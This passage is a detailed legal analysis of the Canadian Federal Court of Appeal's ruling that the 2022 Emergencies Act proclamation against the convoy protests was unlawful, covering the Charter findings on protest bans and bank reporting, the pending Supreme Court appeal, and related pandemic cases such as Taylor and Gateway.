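It is harder to decide what counts as violence against property. Mosley accepted that damaging critical infrastructure could qualify, such as in an attack that cut off the energy needed to heat homes and run industries. The blockades had stopped traffic on bridges without damaging them. The government argued that making infrastructure unusable can endanger people just as much as breaking it. The Federal Court of Appeal rejected this reading as "unwarranted and unreasonable", because it could stifle protests that block pipelines, railways or nuclear plants.

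In one of his better points, the Attorney General replies that on the court's reading even a complete blockade of the country's ports could not be serious violence, although the committee that studied the bill in 1988 discussed exactly that as a possible threat to national security. The blockade would not qualify even if it held up medicine, food and fuel. A hospital could run out of insulin even if the protesters damaged nothing at the port.

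The court said that Parliament can widen the definition if it wants to. The existing definition may also leave some room. In its conclusion on the point, the court excluded "purely economic consequences or speculative disruption of essential goods and services", and the effects of a blockade that was demonstrably about to kill patients would be neither. But the court's broader remarks about unusable infrastructure suggest that the definition would still not cover such a blockade. It would help if the Supreme Court settled which reading is right.

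The judges also interpreted only this part of the definition. The government did not rely on espionage, sabotage or foreign-influenced activity in 2022, so the judges had no reason to decide what those terms cover.

### The evidence of a threat

After settling the meaning of serious violence, the court found little evidence of it outside Coutts. In its Section 58 Explanation, the government wrote mostly about trade and about what might happen if the protests continued. It warned that the convoy "could" increase support for violent extremism. It also mentioned bomb threats to Vancouver hospitals and suspicious packages sent to members of Parliament in Nova Scotia, but conceded that it had not yet linked either to the convoy.

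The weapons at Coutts were a clear threat of serious violence, and the court accepted that ministers had given them great weight. But police had already dealt with that danger under the Criminal Code. The government argued that there might be more plots like the one at Coutts. Justin Trudeau told the Rouleau inquiry that there had not yet been any serious violence, but that "we could not say that there was no potential for serious violence". His worry was understandable, but the Act requires ministers to have grounds to believe that a threat exists, not just to be unable to rule one out.

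The advice to ministers was also cautious. According to the minutes that the Canadian Civil Liberties Association cites, Jody Thomas, the national security and intelligence adviser, told the cabinet on 13 February that there was "potential for a breakthrough in Ottawa". She described the threat from violent extremists as "stable". CSIS advised that invoking the Act would probably strengthen anti-government narratives and might increase the number of Canadians with extreme views.

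The next day, the acting Clerk of the Privy Council recommended in a memorandum that Trudeau invoke the Act. She reported no current evidence of significant involvement by extremist groups, but judged that possible harm to "social cohesion, national unity, and Canada's international reputation" fitted the definition of a threat to security. She added that this conclusion "may be vulnerable to challenge".

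CSIS concluded that the protests did not meet the definition. Every party agreed that this view did not bind the cabinet, but the appeal court thought it should have carried "substantial weight" because assessing such threats is one of the agency's main jobs.

Officials seem to have recognized the difficulty. On the morning of 14 February, Thomas asked on the Clerk's behalf for an alternative threat assessment covering the people involved, their weapons and their motives. The Clerk told Trudeau in a memorandum that a more detailed assessment would follow separately. She later testified that no such written assessment existed, and Trudeau decided without one. The court called this "another critical factor".

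Daly draws the general lesson from this part of the ruling that a decision-maker may sometimes have a duty to look for more information, or at least may risk a court holding it against them if they don't. The Attorney General argued that the cabinet did not have to wait for further assessments, or for violence to break out. The judges accepted that these arguments might justify acting quickly once there was evidence of a threat, but not that they could replace the evidence.

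That seems fair on this record, since the government's own experts had reached the opposite view and nobody had written down why they were wrong. The rule would be harsh for a government with a credible warning, no contrary advice and only a few hours to act, but the court did not extend it to that situation.

### Whether existing law and the provinces could cope

The government had even more difficulty showing that there was a national emergency. It relied on danger to Canadians' lives, health or safety rather than a threat to the country's sovereignty or territorial integrity, so it also had to meet the condition about the provinces. The appeal court found nothing in the Section 58 Explanation to suggest that anyone's health or safety was in serious danger. It acknowledged that the protests were stressful for people in Ottawa but saw no evidence that people there were in danger.

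The judges read these conditions strictly because a proclamation intrudes on provincial powers. Parliament's definition of a national emergency closely follows the language Supreme Court judges used about the federal emergency power in the *Anti-Inflation Reference* (1976). The appeal court inferred from this that Parliament meant the Act only for exceptional cases. The Attorney General replies that nobody had challenged the Act's constitutionality, so the court had no reason to read it narrowly.

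In *Emergency! The Federal Court of Appeal and the Emergencies Act Decision* (2026), Mark Mancini, who writes a newsletter on administrative law, defends the court's approach. He argues that there is good reason to prefer a reading of a statute that complies with the constitution over one that violates it. But he warns against taking this idea too far, because judges can make reasonableness review as demanding as they like if they keep finding important interests in the background.

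The court listed existing offences that police could have used, including assault, carrying weapons to a public meeting, blocking a highway to intimidate people and disobeying a court order. The National Defence Act also allows the armed forces to help with law enforcement in some circumstances. The government argued in court that the Criminal Code's provisions on riots and unlawful assemblies are meant for gatherings already under way and would not have stopped new blockades from forming. It also argued that soldiers lacked the equipment and training. These may be good arguments, but neither the Section 58 Explanation nor the Clerk's memorandum contains them, so under *Vavilov* the government raised them too late.

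Redactions weakened the government's position further. The minutes show that on 13 February ministers discussed using the military, but the government had blacked out the discussion, so the court remarked that "we will never know" what they thought. In its application to the Supreme Court, the government calls it "extraordinary" to suggest that the cabinet should have sent in troops, which would have been a much greater intrusion on people's rights. The complaint is a little unfair, because the court's point was that the government had left no explanation of why it rejected an option it had considered.

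The court also thought the government had misidentified the problem in Ottawa, where police had enough legal powers but too few officers. A proclamation does not add officers, but Ontario could have sent provincial police, and the RCMP can enforce the Criminal Code anywhere in the country.

This reasoning is persuasive about most of the measures, but less so about the Regulations' power to compel tow truck drivers, who had refused to help. Mosley had said only that it was "not clear" to him why provincial law could not have compelled them. If the government had explained why in February 2022, this part of the case might have looked different.

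Most premiers told Trudeau on the morning of 14 February that they could cope and that using the Act would be divisive or unnecessary. Only Ontario, British Columbia and Newfoundland appear to have supported it. The Federal Court of Appeal found it a "serious deficiency" that the government did not engage with these objections anywhere in its reasons. Mosley had called the proclamation's claim that the emergency existed throughout Canada "an overstatement of the situation known to the Government at that time".

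The Attorney General tried to avoid the premiers' objections by pointing to the Act's reference to the capacity of "a province". On this reading, it was enough that one province could not cope, or that the crisis crossed provincial borders and no single province could end it. The court pointed out that the singular normally includes the plural in federal statutes, and that the French text of the Act uses the plural. Under the Attorney General's reading, every problem that crossed a border would also meet the test, because no province can act outside its own territory.

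The government also cited requests from Alberta and Manitoba for federal help. But by 14 February both provinces thought the Act was unnecessary, and the court regarded such requests as normal in a federation. The government's own 1987 working paper on the bill had counted ordinary federal assistance as part of what a province can do.

The appeal court corrected Mosley on one point. He had read the Act as requiring the federal government to wait while the provinces worked out whether they could cope. The appeal judges thought waiting indefinitely would be "manifestly irresponsible" and confirmed that provinces have no general veto.

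The Attorney General of Canada says that the ruling gives provinces a veto, because a province can decline to use its powers and leave the federal government unable to step in. "Veto" is an overstatement, since a province that lacks the capacity to respond cannot block a proclamation by claiming otherwise. But the practical concern is valid, because if a province has enough police and refuses to send them, the residents of an occupied city may have to wait for help unless the danger is grave enough to threaten the country's security or territorial integrity.

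### Reasonableness in name, correctness in substance?

The Attorney General's most serious complaint is that the courts said they were applying the reasonableness standard but applied correctness instead. He argues that both courts interpreted the Act and assessed the evidence for themselves, then used their own conclusions as a "yardstick" to judge the government's.

Of the two rulings, Mosley's is easier to attack. The government complained that he spent ten paragraphs on his own findings about the national emergency before mentioning the Section 58 Explanation. Near the end, he expressed sympathy for the ministers and wrote that, in their place, "I may have agreed that it was necessary to invoke the Act". He acknowledged that he had "the benefit of hindsight" and a fuller record than the GIC had.

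Mancini, who supports the outcome, calls this passage "contestable" and had predicted that the government would seize on it. The passage contains a damaging admission about hindsight. But Mosley also thought that he might have made the same decision as the ministers and still held it unlawful, which suggests that he was not simply imposing his own preference.

The appeal court found Mosley's remark that he might have agreed with the ministers "curious" and declined to speculate about it. An appeal court in these cases reviews the government's decision for itself, so an unreasonable proclamation would fail even if Mosley had made errors. His possible agreement with the ministers did not show that their decision was reasonable, because judges in their position would sometimes make mistakes too.

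The Attorney General says the appeal court should have asked whether the GIC acted reasonably in finding reasonable grounds, but instead asked whether reasonable grounds existed. This difference can decide a case. Suppose ministers have patchy reports of planned attacks in three towns, and one careful reader would find them sufficient while another would not. The proclamation would stand under the Attorney General's question because either view is defensible, whereas under the other question the judge would have to decide which reader is right.

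The appeal court expressly accepted the Attorney General's version of the question, but its headings use the other version. At the end of its discussion of the evidence, it asked whether the Attorney General had "met his burden to show" that the GIC had reasonable grounds. He objects that this reverses the burden of proof, which under *Vavilov* lies on the challenger. The court also said that the decision-maker must establish the reasonableness of its decision, so its wording about the burden was not an isolated slip.

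How much this affected the result depends on the issue. On the meaning of serious violence, the court came close to correctness review. It built a definition from the Criminal Code and earlier cases and measured the government's position against it. *Vavilov* permits something like this when a statute has only one reasonable interpretation. Mosley thought this statute did, and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association agrees.

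Daly argues instead that judges defer to reasons, so they have nothing to defer to when the decision-maker gives none on a legal requirement. This defence works well for the borrowed definition, because the government never offered an alternative meaning. It is less convincing on property, where the government did have a position about disabled infrastructure, and where "serious violence" is loose enough that it is hard to claim the phrase has only one reasonable reading. If the Supreme Court thinks the lower courts deferred too little, it is likely to say so on the property question.

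On existing law and the provinces, by contrast, the court was doing ordinary reasonableness review. A judge can see, without knowing how to clear a blockade, that the government did not explain why the Criminal Code was inadequate or answer the premiers who opposed the emergency declaration. These omissions are probably the government's biggest obstacle in the Supreme Court. A more deferential court would read the Section 58 Explanation more generously and allow for how quickly officials wrote it, but it would still have to find an explanation somewhere in the record.

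The objection that the appeal court judged with hindsight has limited force. The CSIS assessment, the cabinet minutes and the Clerk's memorandum all existed before the proclamation. But to show that police had managed most protests outside Ottawa, the court relied on an RCMP report that officers seem to have written a few hours after the proclamation. Ministers could not have read that report when they made their decision, although they could have known much of what was in it.

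Mancini calls the judgment "orthodox" and finds it notable mainly for being so ordinary. Daly finds it more striking, because common law courts have long tended to defer to governments that declare emergencies. Neither came to the case undecided, since Mancini had already published an argument that the Act sets objective legal limits and Daly had helped one of the challengers.

### Whether the ruling "neuters" the Act

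The Attorney General argues that the lower courts have set an "extremely high, if not unattainable, bar" for using the Act, and that their approach "neuters" it. He says governments facing a crisis have to act on limited information, and that the Act allows for this by requiring only reasonable grounds. If ministers must wait for evidence that would satisfy a court years later, people may be hurt before the government can act.

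The threat condition can be met before anyone is injured, because the definition covers threats as well as acts. If police had found weapons caches like the one at Coutts near several blockades, with signs of a common plan, the government would have had a much stronger case.

The rule about other laws is the more serious difficulty. Almost any act of political violence is already a crime, so some other law will nearly always apply. A government must then show that the law would not work in practice, and the appeal court was not persuaded by a shortage of police. Read strictly, these two points would let very few emergencies qualify. But the court also complained that the government had said little about "why and how" the proclamation would help the police, which implies that the government could satisfy the court by explaining well what the new powers would add.

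The Attorney General of Canada also says that the consequences extend well beyond this Act, to other situations in which officials make hard decisions quickly under statutory powers, including economic threats, public health emergencies and cyber threats. Much would depend on the wording of the statute. A minister who acts against a cyber threat under a broadly worded power should get more leeway from the courts than the cabinet got here. The requirement to give reasons that address contrary advice would be harder to avoid, because it comes from *Vavilov* and applies to government decisions generally.

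### The appeal to the Supreme Court

The government applied for permission to appeal on 17 March 2026. The Supreme Court of Canada granted it on 22 October, according to the docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). The court also allowed the two civil liberties organisations to bring cross-appeals on the Charter. Nagle's case is not part of the appeal.

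The government wants the Supreme Court to decide how judges should review an emergency proclamation, whether the measures breached the Charter, and whether the Governor in Council and the cabinet are the same body for judicial review. The Supreme Court's decision to hear the appeal does not indicate who will win. Until it rules, the Federal Court of Appeal's interpretation binds the Federal Court, where anyone challenging a new proclamation would normally have to start.

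The registrar has set deadlines for written arguments that run from February to May 2027.

| Deadline | What is due |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | The Attorney General's argument on the appeal |
| 1 March 2027 | Requests from others who want to intervene |
| 30 March 2027 | The challengers' arguments on the appeal and cross-appeals |
| 13 April 2027 | The Attorney General's response to the cross-appeals |
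| 10 May 2027 | Arguments from newly admitted interveners |

As of 29 October 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada had not set a date for the hearing.

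## Free expression and bank records: the Charter rulings on the 2022 measures

The two courts held the proclamation unlawful, which left the Regulations and the Economic Order without a legal basis. The judges could have stopped there, but they also decided whether the two instruments breached the Charter. As a result, even if the Supreme Court upholds the proclamation on appeal, the government will still have to win on the Charter to clear the measures.

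The challengers relied on several rights, with mixed results. Whenever a court found a breach, it also found that the government had not justified the breach.

| Charter right | What the challengers objected to | Federal Court | Federal Court of Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression, section 2(b) | Bans on attending, travelling to or supplying certain assemblies | Breach | Breach |
| Peaceful assembly, section 2(c) | The same bans | No breach | Declined to decide |
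| Association, section 2(d) | The same bans | No breach | Nobody appealed |
| Liberty, section 7 | Prison terms of up to five years | No breach | Nobody appealed |
| Search and seizure, section 8 | Freezing accounts | Breach | No breach |
| Search and seizure, section 8 | Making banks report on customers | Breach | Breach |

On freedom of association, Justice Mosley noted that the protesters could still associate in many other ways, according to CTV News' *Which Charter rights did the Emergencies Act breach*.

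### The standard for Charter questions

The judges reviewed the Charter questions for correctness rather than reasonableness because the Supreme Court held in *Vavilov* that constitutional questions need one final answer from the courts. The judges therefore had to decide for themselves whether a ban on assemblies limits free expression, even if ministers reasonably believed that it does not.

The government gets leeway later, under section 1, but it must use evidence, supplemented by common sense, to show that its measure was one of the reasonable options.

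### Why disruptive protest kept its protection

Judges use a test from *Irwin Toy v. Quebec* (1989), a case about advertising to children, to decide whether a measure limits expression. They ask first whether the activity conveys a meaning without violence, and then whether the measure's purpose or effect was to restrict that expression.

The government argued that a blockade is purely physical. A truck parked across a road stops traffic whatever its driver thinks about vaccines, so it might support a protest without expressing anything. The Federal Court of Appeal pointed out that *Irwin Toy* had used unlawful parking as an example of an act that can be expression if it is done to make a point. The court also thought the protesters' choice of place, in front of Parliament and at the border, conveyed meaning.

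Section 2(b) covers disruptive protest, but not violence or threats of violence. The court described protests as "inherently disruptive" and cited an Ontario ruling that a protest remains peaceful even if the protesters are loud and angry. It accepted that the horns, fireworks and late-night street parties were "very annoying" to people living downtown, a milder description than Mosley's "intolerable". Protection at this stage means that the government has to justify stopping the protesters, not that they have a right to sound truck horns at three in the morning. The government should find it easy to justify a noise rule.

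The judges described the horn noise somewhat inconsistently, calling it "non-violent expressive activity" in one paragraph and "non-peaceful" in the next. This did not affect the result, because the ruling rests on other people, who stood on Parliament Hill with signs and did not block or threaten anyone.

### How the Regulations limited expression

Under the Regulations, anyone who took part in an assembly that might lead to a breach of the peace was committing an offence, whatever they did there. The appeal court said the government had tried to end the blockades by "stamping out entire protests".

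Suppose a woman stands quietly near Parliament with a placard while a stranger's truck blocks a road one street away. She has broken the ban on taking part in a prohibited assembly. A neighbour who walks over to join her has broken the ban on travelling to one, and a friend who brings them coffee has broken the ban on providing property to participants. Each could go to prison for up to five years. The ban also covered assemblies where no truck had yet arrived but a blockade could reasonably be expected.

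Mosley had accepted that police would probably not have focused on people like these. Neither court thought this was enough, because the Regulations still let police enforce the ban against them.

### Could narrower rules have worked?

Under section 1 the government had to prove its justification on a balance of probabilities. There was little argument about the early steps. Most of the challengers agreed that clearing the blockades was a pressing and substantial objective, and the two civil liberties organisations conceded that the Regulations had a rational connection to it. The government lost on minimal impairment. The appeal court identified three narrower options:

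- The Governor in Council (GIC) could have limited the Regulations to Ontario and Alberta, where protests had been most active, and added other provinces if necessary. The Act expressly allows an emergency to cover only part of the country.
- It could have written an exception for peaceful protesters.
- It could have banned creating a blockade, and left attendance at a protest alone.

Two provinces had taken the third course before the federal Regulations were made, so the judges did not need hindsight to identify it. On 28 January 2022, Nova Scotia prohibited interrupting the normal flow of traffic on a highway, with fines of $3,000 to $10,000 for individuals and no criminal penalty. Ontario prohibited impeding access to highways and critical infrastructure. Police there could order a person to move and, if the person refused, could remove their truck.

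The court found that the Regulations failed the minimal impairment test, and added only briefly that the government had not shown that their benefits outweighed the harm.

The Attorney General of Canada tells the Supreme Court that the judges misidentified the government's objective. He says it was to end the blockades peacefully and permanently, which included preventing new ones, and that the judges' alternatives would have done this less well or not at all. He relies on *Taylor v. Newfoundland and Labrador*, the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on a pandemic travel restriction, to argue that section 1 does not require perfection judged in hindsight.

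His argument about geography is well supported. On 15 February, when the GIC made the Regulations, protesters were still blocking the crossing at Emerson, Manitoba, and the one at Surrey, British Columbia, reopened only that day. Regulations limited to Ontario and Alberta would not have covered either crossing. The court answered that the GIC could have extended them later. That would not have taken long, since the GIC made the original Regulations a day after the proclamation, but six crossings had closed in two weeks, so ministers had some reason not to wait for another closure.

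His practical objection to an exception for peaceful protesters is that officers at the scene could not have told the people running a blockade from those handing out water, or a driver from a passenger. Police clearing a packed street do need everyone to leave, and the exception would give anyone who stayed an easy excuse. But this explains only a small part of what the Regulations did, because they also applied in towns with no blockade and to a supporter who sent twenty dollars from another province. A rule against staying in named streets after a police warning would have let officers clear Ottawa without sorting the crowd. It would still have limited some peaceful expression, but a judge would probably have found it much easier to justify.

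Rouleau was more sympathetic to the government. The Attorney General of Canada's *Combined Memorandum of Fact and Law*, filed in the appeal court, quotes his view that the cabinet "went to significant lengths to tailor the prohibition". Rouleau pointed out that protests lawfully continued outside Milk River, Alberta, and at the Canadian War Museum in Ottawa. Those examples show that the government did not ban all protest, but they do not help a person who wanted to hold a placard on Parliament Hill.

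The complaint about effectiveness is also weaker under the appeal court's test than the Attorney General suggests. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Hutterian Brethren* (2009), a narrower measure has to achieve the objective well enough, but not necessarily to exactly the same degree. The disagreement is about how much less effective an option can be in an emergency before the government may reject it, and the Supreme Court may have to settle that.

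### Freezing an account is not a seizure

The Economic Order required banks to stop dealing with designated persons, which froze their accounts, and to look for those people among their customers and report them to the RCMP or CSIS. Mosley held that both requirements breached section 8. The appeal court disagreed with him about the freezing.

Mosley thought most people would say the government had seized an account if its owner could not get at the money. CTV News' *'Freedom Convoy' organizer suing Ottawa for using Emergencies Act to freeze accounts* reports that he criticized the government for not requiring "some objective standard" before a bank could freeze an account.

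The appeal court replied that section 8 protects privacy, not property. Under *R. v. Laroche* (2002), taking property counts as a seizure only if it also affects privacy during a criminal or administrative investigation. The freeze alone gave nobody any information about the customer. The challengers had argued that the freeze could not be separated from the police investigation, because the conduct that made someone a designated person was also an offence. The court attributed the connection to the investigation to the reporting duty.

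This leaves a gap, because a family that could not pay its rent because of a freeze may well have suffered more than one whose bank sent a transaction record to the police, yet only the second has a claim under section 8. The Canadian Bill of Rights, which also binds the GIC in an emergency, might fill the gap, because it protects property against loss without "due process of law". The court declined to decide whether it does. Kristen Nagle, who raised the issue, had no standing and no frozen account. Edward Cornell and Vincent Gircys, whose accounts the banks had frozen, did not raise it. The Attorney General of Saskatchewan raised it as an intervener, but interveners may not add new issues to a case. A future applicant with a frozen account could still make the argument.

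### Making banks search for the police

The government conceded that the reporting rules authorised searches but argued that the searches were reasonable. It had to show this because a search without a warrant is presumed unreasonable.

How strictly a court examines a search depends partly on the search's purpose. Inspecting a restaurant's kitchen requires fewer safeguards than looking for evidence of a crime. The Attorney General argued that the Economic Order was regulatory, like the kitchen inspection, because its purpose was to discourage people from joining the blockades.

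The Federal Court of Appeal accepted that this may have been the main purpose, but looked at how the Order worked alongside the Regulations. A designated person was by definition breaking the Regulations and could be prosecuted for it. Denis Beaudoin, the RCMP's director of financial crime, who had designed the process for sharing information with the banks, said in an affidavit that some of the names came from criminal investigations by the Ottawa and Ontario police. Other information concerned trucks and other vehicles in downtown Ottawa. Bank records sent to the RCMP could be evidence of an offence, and nothing in the Order stopped the police from using them that way. The court therefore examined the scheme "relatively closely", in effect applying a level of scrutiny between that for an inspection and that for a criminal search.

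It found these defects:

- **No prior approval.** A bank had to report a customer without a warrant or a decision by anyone neutral.
- **A low standard.** The bank needed only "reason to believe" that property belonged to a designated person.
- **No notice.** The police did not contact the suspects they had identified before sharing their information.
- **No review.** The Order gave customers no way to challenge their designation or the disclosure of their records.
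- **No reliable method.** The Order did not explain how to identify a designated person. The RCMP gave banks some names, but also told them to "leverage the news" and rely on social media.
- **No limit on use.** Police could use the records to investigate and prosecute.

The court called the idea of banks relying on news and social media "troubling in the extreme". It was concerned that the scheme had so little to prevent banks from reporting large numbers of innocent people, though it did not find that this had happened.

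The judges explained their finding about "reason to believe" less fully than their others. The Attorney General argued that the phrase sets an objective standard, and it resembles the "reasonable grounds" that the Act requires of ministers. The judges called it "relatively lax" without saying exactly how it differs from "reasonable grounds". Their point is easier to accept in context, because a bank employee with only a customer's transactions and some social media posts will struggle to form a reasonable belief.

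### Justifying the searches

By this stage, the government was unlikely to succeed under section 1. Section 8 prohibits only unreasonable searches, so a judge who finds a breach has already weighed the state's needs against privacy and seldom reaches a different result under section 1. The court again found the objective pressing and substantial, since the protests could have become seriously violent. It did not discuss rational connection separately, and it relied on the same defects in its minimal impairment analysis.

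The court suggested the Order could have barred police from using the records to investigate or prosecute people under the emergency rules, or allowed it only with a court's permission. The Order could also have given banks a reliable source of names, set a higher standard of suspicion, required approval in advance or created a way to challenge a disclosure.

The Attorney General of Canada objects that these are criminal law requirements, suited to tools such as wiretaps. He says the real aim was to persuade people to go home without police using force, and Rouleau had found the measure "highly impactful" and "proportionate". Requiring approval for every disclosure might indeed have slowed the banks when speed mattered.

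But the restriction on use would have taken very little time to add. If the government did not want the records as evidence, it would have lost nothing by promising not to use them that way. It also could have included that promise, and a way for customers to correct mistakes, without foreseeing how the protests would end. The hindsight argument is therefore weaker here than it is for the Regulations.

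### The undecided question of peaceful assembly

Mosley found that the ban on assemblies did not breach section 2(c) of the Charter, which protects "freedom of peaceful assembly". He held that the right does not cover gatherings that use physical force, including long occupations that stop residents from going about their daily lives. He also relied on the Act, which expressly lets the GIC ban assemblies likely to breach the peace.

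The Canadian Civil Liberties Association and the Canadian Constitution Foundation cross-appealed. They argued that the judge could not find under section 2(b) that the Regulations silenced peaceful protesters and then, under section 2(c), treat the same protesters as part of a forceful occupation.

In reply, the Attorney General of Canada stressed the word "peaceful". He argued that using vehicles to close a street is a coercive act, separate from any assembly, and that the state need not "sit by idly" until a gathering becomes violent. He accepted that ordinary disruption is part of peaceful assembly, so his argument depends on where disruption becomes force.

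The appeal court declined to decide whether the measures also breached freedom of peaceful assembly. Once courts find that a measure breaches one section 2 freedom, they often leave aside other section 2 claims based on the same facts, and the judges thought the ruling on expression covered the protesters' interest in gathering. They dismissed the cross-appeals, but called Justice Mosley's reasons "relatively cursory" and said they should not be taken to agree with him.

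They were right to keep their distance, because an Act of Parliament that authorises a ban cannot determine how far a constitutional right extends. Mosley's reliance on the Act therefore proves little. The organisations' argument about the placard-holder also seems hard to answer. Canadian courts have said little about section 2(c), but the Supreme Court may say more now that it has let both organisations cross-appeal.

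### Orders that make a company search its own records

A government cannot avoid the Charter by having a company do the searching. The Charter does not normally bind banks, but the appeal court held that the Economic Order had "effectively deputized" them as agents of the RCMP. The same reasoning would probably apply to a phone company ordered to look for certain callers. It would probably also apply to an AI provider ordered to search users' conversations for signs of a planned attack, though no Canadian court has yet decided such a case.

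Some such orders may still be lawful without a warrant, because the court considered the scheme as a whole and accepted that a regulatory search may need less rigorous review. Whether a warrant is needed depends largely on what the state may do with the results. The government will have difficulty justifying an order without a judge's prior approval if police can use the results to prosecute the customer. If the order rules out that use, a company might lawfully report first and have a neutral reviewer check afterwards, although the appeal court did not have to decide whether that would be enough.

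The order also has to specify what to look for, in terms the company can apply to its records. Banks had to guess under the Economic Order, and an AI provider would have a similar problem with an order to report "dangerous" users, since a novelist and a would-be bomber may ask some of the same questions.

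## Pandemic orders: when courts accepted emergency limits on rights

In February 2026, a few weeks after the Federal Court of Appeal ruled against the convoy measures, the Supreme Court upheld an emergency rule that had affected far more people. In *Taylor v. Newfoundland and Labrador*, all nine judges agreed that the province was justified in barring most other Canadians from entering in the spring of 2020. The case was the first constitutional challenge to a pandemic emergency measure to reach the Court. Appeal courts in several provinces had already upheld limits on worship and gatherings. Alberta's health orders failed because the people who made the decisions lacked the legal authority to do so.

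### The travel ban in Taylor

Newfoundland and Labrador declared a public health emergency on 18 March 2020. At the end of April, its Chief Medical Officer of Health used powers under a provincial statute to bar entry to everyone except residents, essential workers without symptoms and people from certain towns on the Labrador–Quebec border. A later order let others apply for an exemption in extenuating circumstances, but they needed approval before they travelled.

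When her mother died unexpectedly, Kimberley Taylor, who lived in Nova Scotia, asked to enter another province for the burial. Officials refused, then changed their minds eight days later, according to Slaw's *Summaries Sunday* (2026). Taylor and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association asked the courts to declare that the travel ban infringed section 6 of the Charter.

Section 6(1) gives citizens the right "to enter, remain in and leave Canada". Section 6(2) lets citizens and permanent residents move to any province to live or work. The province argued that neither provision gave anyone a right simply to cross a provincial border, and that section 6(1) was about exile and banishment. The judge who first heard the case found such a right in section 6(1), but held that it had to "give way to the common good". The province's Court of Appeal declined to decide the case because the ban had ended,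 although both sides wanted a ruling. The Supreme Court held that this was a mistake, given the "clear social cost" of leaving the question open.

The Supreme Court judges disagreed only about where the right comes from. Five found it in both sections 6(1) and 6(2), three only in section 6(2), and Justice Malcolm Rowe only in section 6(1), which would limit it to citizens. The majority took the right seriously. York University's *Travel Bans in Taylor v Newfoundland and Labrador* (2026) notes that the majority recalled the wartime internment of Japanese Canadians and the "pass system" that stopped Indigenous people from leaving reserves without a federal agent's approval.

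### Uncertainty and minimal impairment

The province therefore had to justify the ban under section 1. The majority accepted that the ban's aim, to prevent illness and death from travellers bringing in the virus, was pressing and substantial. It said that the minimal impairment test does not demand perfection, that judges must not apply it with hindsight, and that governments are entitled to deference, particularly in a health emergency. The majority agreed with the first judge that no less restrictive alternative would have protected people about as well.

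*Extreme circumstances call for extreme measures* (2026), an analysis by the law firm BLG, explains that the Court upheld the ban while acknowledging how little anyone knew about COVID-19 when the province imposed it. The majority called the limit "carefully tailored", given how vulnerable the province's population and hospitals were. At the last step of the test, it held that the public health benefits "outweighed the temporary limits on free movement" (quoted in Mach, *SCC says Newfoundland and Labrador COVID-19 travel ban breached rights*, 2026).

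The province and many of the interveners had asked the Court to add the precautionary principle to the section 1 test. This principle, from environmental law, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off action against serious or irreversible harm. The majority declined, reasoning that the existing test already lets judges account for uncertainty by deferring to governments on complex policy even when the evidence is inconclusive.

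In the convoy appeal, the Attorney General of Canada relies on paragraphs 208 and 245 of *Taylor*, which discuss perfection and hindsight. The Federal Court of Appeal ruled before *Taylor* came out, but it used *Hutterian Brethren* (2009), where the Supreme Court had already said that a limit need not be "perfectly calibrated, judged in hindsight".

The facts of *Taylor* may help the government more than the two paragraphs do. The travel ban kept out many healthy people because airport officials could not tell who was infected. The government similarly argues that officials could not sort the crowd in Ottawa. If this reasoning allows a province to turn away a healthy mourner, the federal government could perhaps use it to justify removing peaceful protesters.

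The comparison is fair for the streets around Parliament, but not for the parts of the Regulations that applied to people far from any blockade. The courts in *Taylor* also found that no alternative would have worked about as well, which the government failed to show in the convoy case. *Taylor* was only about the Charter, so it cannot show that the proclamation was lawful.

### How Manitoba proved its case

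Under *Taylor*, judges should defer when the science is uncertain. The Manitoba Court of Appeal's decision in *Gateway Bible Baptist Church et al v Manitoba et al* (2023) better shows how they do this when each side brings its own scientists.

In November 2020, Manitoba's Chief Public Health Officer, Dr. Brent Roussin, closed places of worship, limited public gatherings to five people and restricted visits to private homes. Versions of these orders stayed in force until 22 January 2021. Seven churches and three individuals challenged them. The province conceded that the orders limited freedom of religion, expression and peaceful assembly, so the only Charter question was whether those limits were justified.

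Both sides filed expert reports, and lawyers cross-examined many of the witnesses in court. The churches relied on Dr. Jay Bhattacharya, a co-author of the Great Barrington Declaration, which proposed letting people at low risk live normally and build up immunity while governments protected the vulnerable. They also challenged the tests behind the province's case counts, citing studies in which only about 30% of positive samples likely came from infectious people. Roussin replied that he used the daily totals to track the disease's spread, which did not require every positive case to be infectious.

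The judge at the first hearing found some of the churches' evidence "thought provoking" but preferred the province's. That largely settled the scientific dispute, because an appeal court overturns findings of fact only for a "palpable and overriding error". A challenger who loses the argument between experts at the first hearing can therefore rarely reopen it on appeal.

The province also had strong data to support its orders. By 10 November, Manitoba had the highest rate of active cases in the country, cases were doubling every two weeks, and more than 10% of tests were positive. Milder restrictions had not stopped this. When the churches asked why shops could open with masks and distancing while they could not, the province answered that shoppers pass each other briefly, whereas a congregation sits together and sings. The court accepted the distinction, noting that Manitoba had treated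 cinemas and restaurants much like churches and had still allowed services online or in parked cars.

### Where precaution did the work

Manitoba's evidence was weakest on outdoor gatherings. One of its experts, Dr. Jason Kindrachuk, agreed that broad transmission at outdoor events had not been seen. The province argued that it could not rule out the risk in a dense crowd, especially if people were shouting, and that distancing and masks would be hard to enforce there. The appeal court agreed that nobody could fault the province for taking a "precautionary approach".

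Precaution helped Manitoba's government but not the federal government in the convoy case, because the two were trying to prove different things. Nobody in Manitoba disputed that there was a deadly epidemic, and the experts understood why close contact spread it, so precaution only helped to decide how far the restrictions could reach. The federal government needed something like precaution to show that there was a threat at all, and Prime Minister Trudeau's statement that ministers could not rule out serious violence was not enough.

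Even so, being unable to rule out a risk is a weak reason to stop six people from protesting in a park. In *The Precautionary Principle as a Justification for Limiting Constitutional Rights*, Labelle Eastaugh argues that the definitions of precaution in the pandemic cases were "unacceptably vague". He would keep only the weakest version, which says that scientific uncertainty does not prevent the state from acting. That version removes an objection to the government's case but does not prove any of it. The majority in *Taylor* seems to have taken a similar position, since it refused to make precaution a separate principle and left the burden of justification on the state.

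The ban on hindsight was also a little one-sided in *Gateway*. The first judge would not let the churches second-guess officials who had no time for "trial and error". But when he weighed the benefits of the orders, he relied on the later fall in cases, which the province's models had predicted. It would be fairer to bar both sides from relying on later events, or to let both do so.

### British Columbia's two results

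The British Columbia Court of Appeal had reached a similar result six months earlier in *Beaudoin v. British Columbia* (2022). The provincial health officer, Dr. Bonnie Henry, had banned in-person worship while leaving some other places open. Three churches and their leaders said the ban was unjustified and discriminatory.

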